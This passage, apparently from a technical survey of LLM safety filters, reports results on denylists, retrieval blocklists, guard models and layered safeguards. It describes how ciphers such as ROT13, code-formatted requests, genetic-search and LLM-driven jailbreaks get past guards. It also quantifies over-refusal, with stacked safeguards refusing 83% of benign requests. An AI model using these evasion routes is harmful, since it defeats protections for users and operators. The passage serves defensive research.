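| Guard | Text it checked | Harmful requests that succeeded | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard | Original | 77% | 48.2% |
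| WildGuard | Restatement | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard | Restatement and text before decoding | 43% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Restatement | 78% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Restatement and text before decoding | 49% | 35.5% |

Llama Guard blocked 94% of requests written as computer code, but only 21% after the model restated them in prose. Checking the text both before and after decoding fixed this, with a small drawback for Llama Guard and a large one for WildGuard.

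A list filter should likewise check both the original and the decoded text, because a decoder can remove a listed string that appears in the original. Decoding with a model also takes away much of a list's speed advantage. The full system took 1.9 times as long as the guard alone.

The average success rate across disguises greatly understates the remaining risk. With the best guard and no decoding, the average disguise succeeded 17% to 20% of the time, depending on the target model, but 66% to 82% of the harmful requests succeeded in at least one form. Blocking one disguise therefore does little to stop a user who can switch to another.

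### Retrieved examples as evidence

Meta's Class-RAG retrieves similar examples, as a retrieval blocklist does, but uses a language model to classify the request. The system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, each with a short explanation (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024). A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B then reads them alongside the new request and outputs the probability that the request is unsafe.

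In the recipe chatbot, "Where can I buy a lemon tart?" might match both the blocked question about making one and an allowed question about where to buy bread. A model given both examples can identify the new question as a request for a shop, which a similarity threshold cannot do.

Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG on safe and unsafe prompts for image generators. They disguised both kinds in eight ways, including typos, added punctuation and look-alike characters, but used no ciphers. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On one test set, Class-RAG averaged 0.938 and the same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval averaged 0.908. The largest improvement was on look-alike characters, from 0.697 to 0.805. On a second test set, the averages were almost equal, at 0.920 and 0.915.

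Retrieval helped more on an unfamiliar dataset, where adding examples to the library improved the average score without any retraining:

| Examples added | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples produced 60% of the total gain. All the added examples came from the same datasets as the test examples, though from separate portions, so an operator with less relevant examples should expect a smaller gain.

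An operator can add a block within minutes or hours, but adding safe examples to the library may not remove an unwanted one. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library to see whether the model would follow the examples. It changed its verdict to "unsafe" for over 99% of the safe prompts it had previously allowed, but to "safe" for only 12% of the unsafe prompts. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama's safety training.

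These results are now mainly of historical interest because the model dates from 2024. Later systems, including the filter described earlier that stores attack strategies, still give a model retrieved evidence. *LiSA* (2026), which has a similar aim to Class-RAG, organises occasional user reports into reusable guidance so that a fixed guardrail can adapt without retraining.

### Escalating a match

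A filter can also use a match to send a request to a slower, more accurate check. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of hidden messages in text written by language models, uses this kind of routing. Text with suspicious Unicode characters goes to a cleaning program, other flagged text goes to a model that rewrites it, and the rest passes unchanged.

The keyword filter tested by Hasan and colleagues shows what an operator could gain. It blocked about 82% of harmful prompts and 31% of benign ones. Suppose a second check blocks 95% of the harmful prompts that reach it and 2% of the benign ones:

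harmful blocked = 0.82 × 0.95 ≈ 78%

benign blocked = 0.31 × 0.02 ≈ 0.6%

The harm gap rises from 0.51 to 0.77. If most traffic is benign, the second check runs on about a third of requests. If the judge takes 0.664 seconds per prompt, as ARBITER does, the average delay would be about 0.2 seconds. The second check may do worse than this in practice, because benign requests that contain alarming words are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

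Escalating only matches can't catch requests that the first filter misses. A ROT13 request, for example, matches no entry and never reaches the second check. The operator should therefore also escalate text that the first filter can't read. If the second check can read that text, the operator doesn't have to pass or block all of it.

### Checking the response

The target model may decode a disguised question and answer it in plain English. If a user writes a question about lemon tarts in ROT13, a denylist applied to the response may find "tart" in the answer. Checking the response can also help when the request was in an image or spread over several messages.

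*Unread or Unenforced?* cites a 2026 study by Xin and colleagues in which at least one input or output filter caught nearly every jailbreak tested. A second model that checked the answers did best among the defences for small open models compared earlier. Neither result comes from a denylist applied to responses, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test response checks with their decoder.

A response check can miss an answer that explains how to line a tin with pastry without using the word "tart", or one that the user asked to have encoded. It can also flag harmless answers, since a bakery's chatbot will mention tarts in many of them. The operator also pays to generate each response it blocks.

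### What seven layers added

Combining filters works best when they miss different attacks. If two filters miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is:

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 10%, independent filters together miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* Two were lightweight filters for unlikely or odd-looking text, and two were probes that read the model's internal activations. The others were a system prompt that encourages refusals, a method that takes a majority vote over altered copies of the request, and a guard model that checks the request and the response.

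They attacked each safeguard with a genetic search, which recombines sentences to find a prompt that works, and with a language model that rewrites its own prompts. The benign requests covered the same subjects as the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Success of genetic search | Success of LLM attacker | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
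| Odd-token filter | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Early-layer probe | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Refusal prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Vote over altered copies | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| All seven | 0.02 | – | 0.83 |

Against the genetic search, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six defences gave no measurable further protection but raised the share of benign requests refused from 26% to 83%. Without the guard, the other six together reduced the attack's success rate to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The guard was much weaker against the LLM attacker, which succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts as the genetic search.

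If several independent filters can each block a request, their combined false positive rate is:

combined rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

where each f is one filter's false positive rate. For the seven refusal rates in the table, this gives 0.81, close to the measured 0.83. But the agreement is largely a coincidence, because two departures from independence nearly cancelled out.

The safeguards often refused the same benign requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that at least one safeguard, used on its own, refused only 60% of the requests. Some of this overlap comes from the target model, which refused 8% without any safeguard, so the formula counts its refusals seven times. Of the 100 requests, the assembled system refused another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the altered copies change what the model processes, and together they caused refusals that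 neither caused separately.

Their safeguards didn't include a denylist or retrieval blocklist, but those two wouldn't make errors independently either. If both contain the lemon tart question, both may block a harmless question about where to buy a lemon tart. Both may also miss the same ROT13 request, in which case the second list adds no protection against it.

### Jobs that suit the lists

A denylist still suits strings that have almost no innocent use, such as leaked passwords, and it can check both requests and responses for them. An inexpensive filter can also work well against repeated attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt with one fixed attack suffix but none of the prompts from the genetic search. Most of the cost of a denylist is staff time spent reviewing entries, maintaining the look-alike table and investigating false matches.

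A retrieval blocklist is better for reworded copies of known attacks and for widely reused jailbreak templates. It can also supply examples to a judge or select which requests to send to one. The operator has to embed each request and recalibrate the threshold after changing the embedding model. Staff also need to check new entries, especially encoded attacks, before they take effect.
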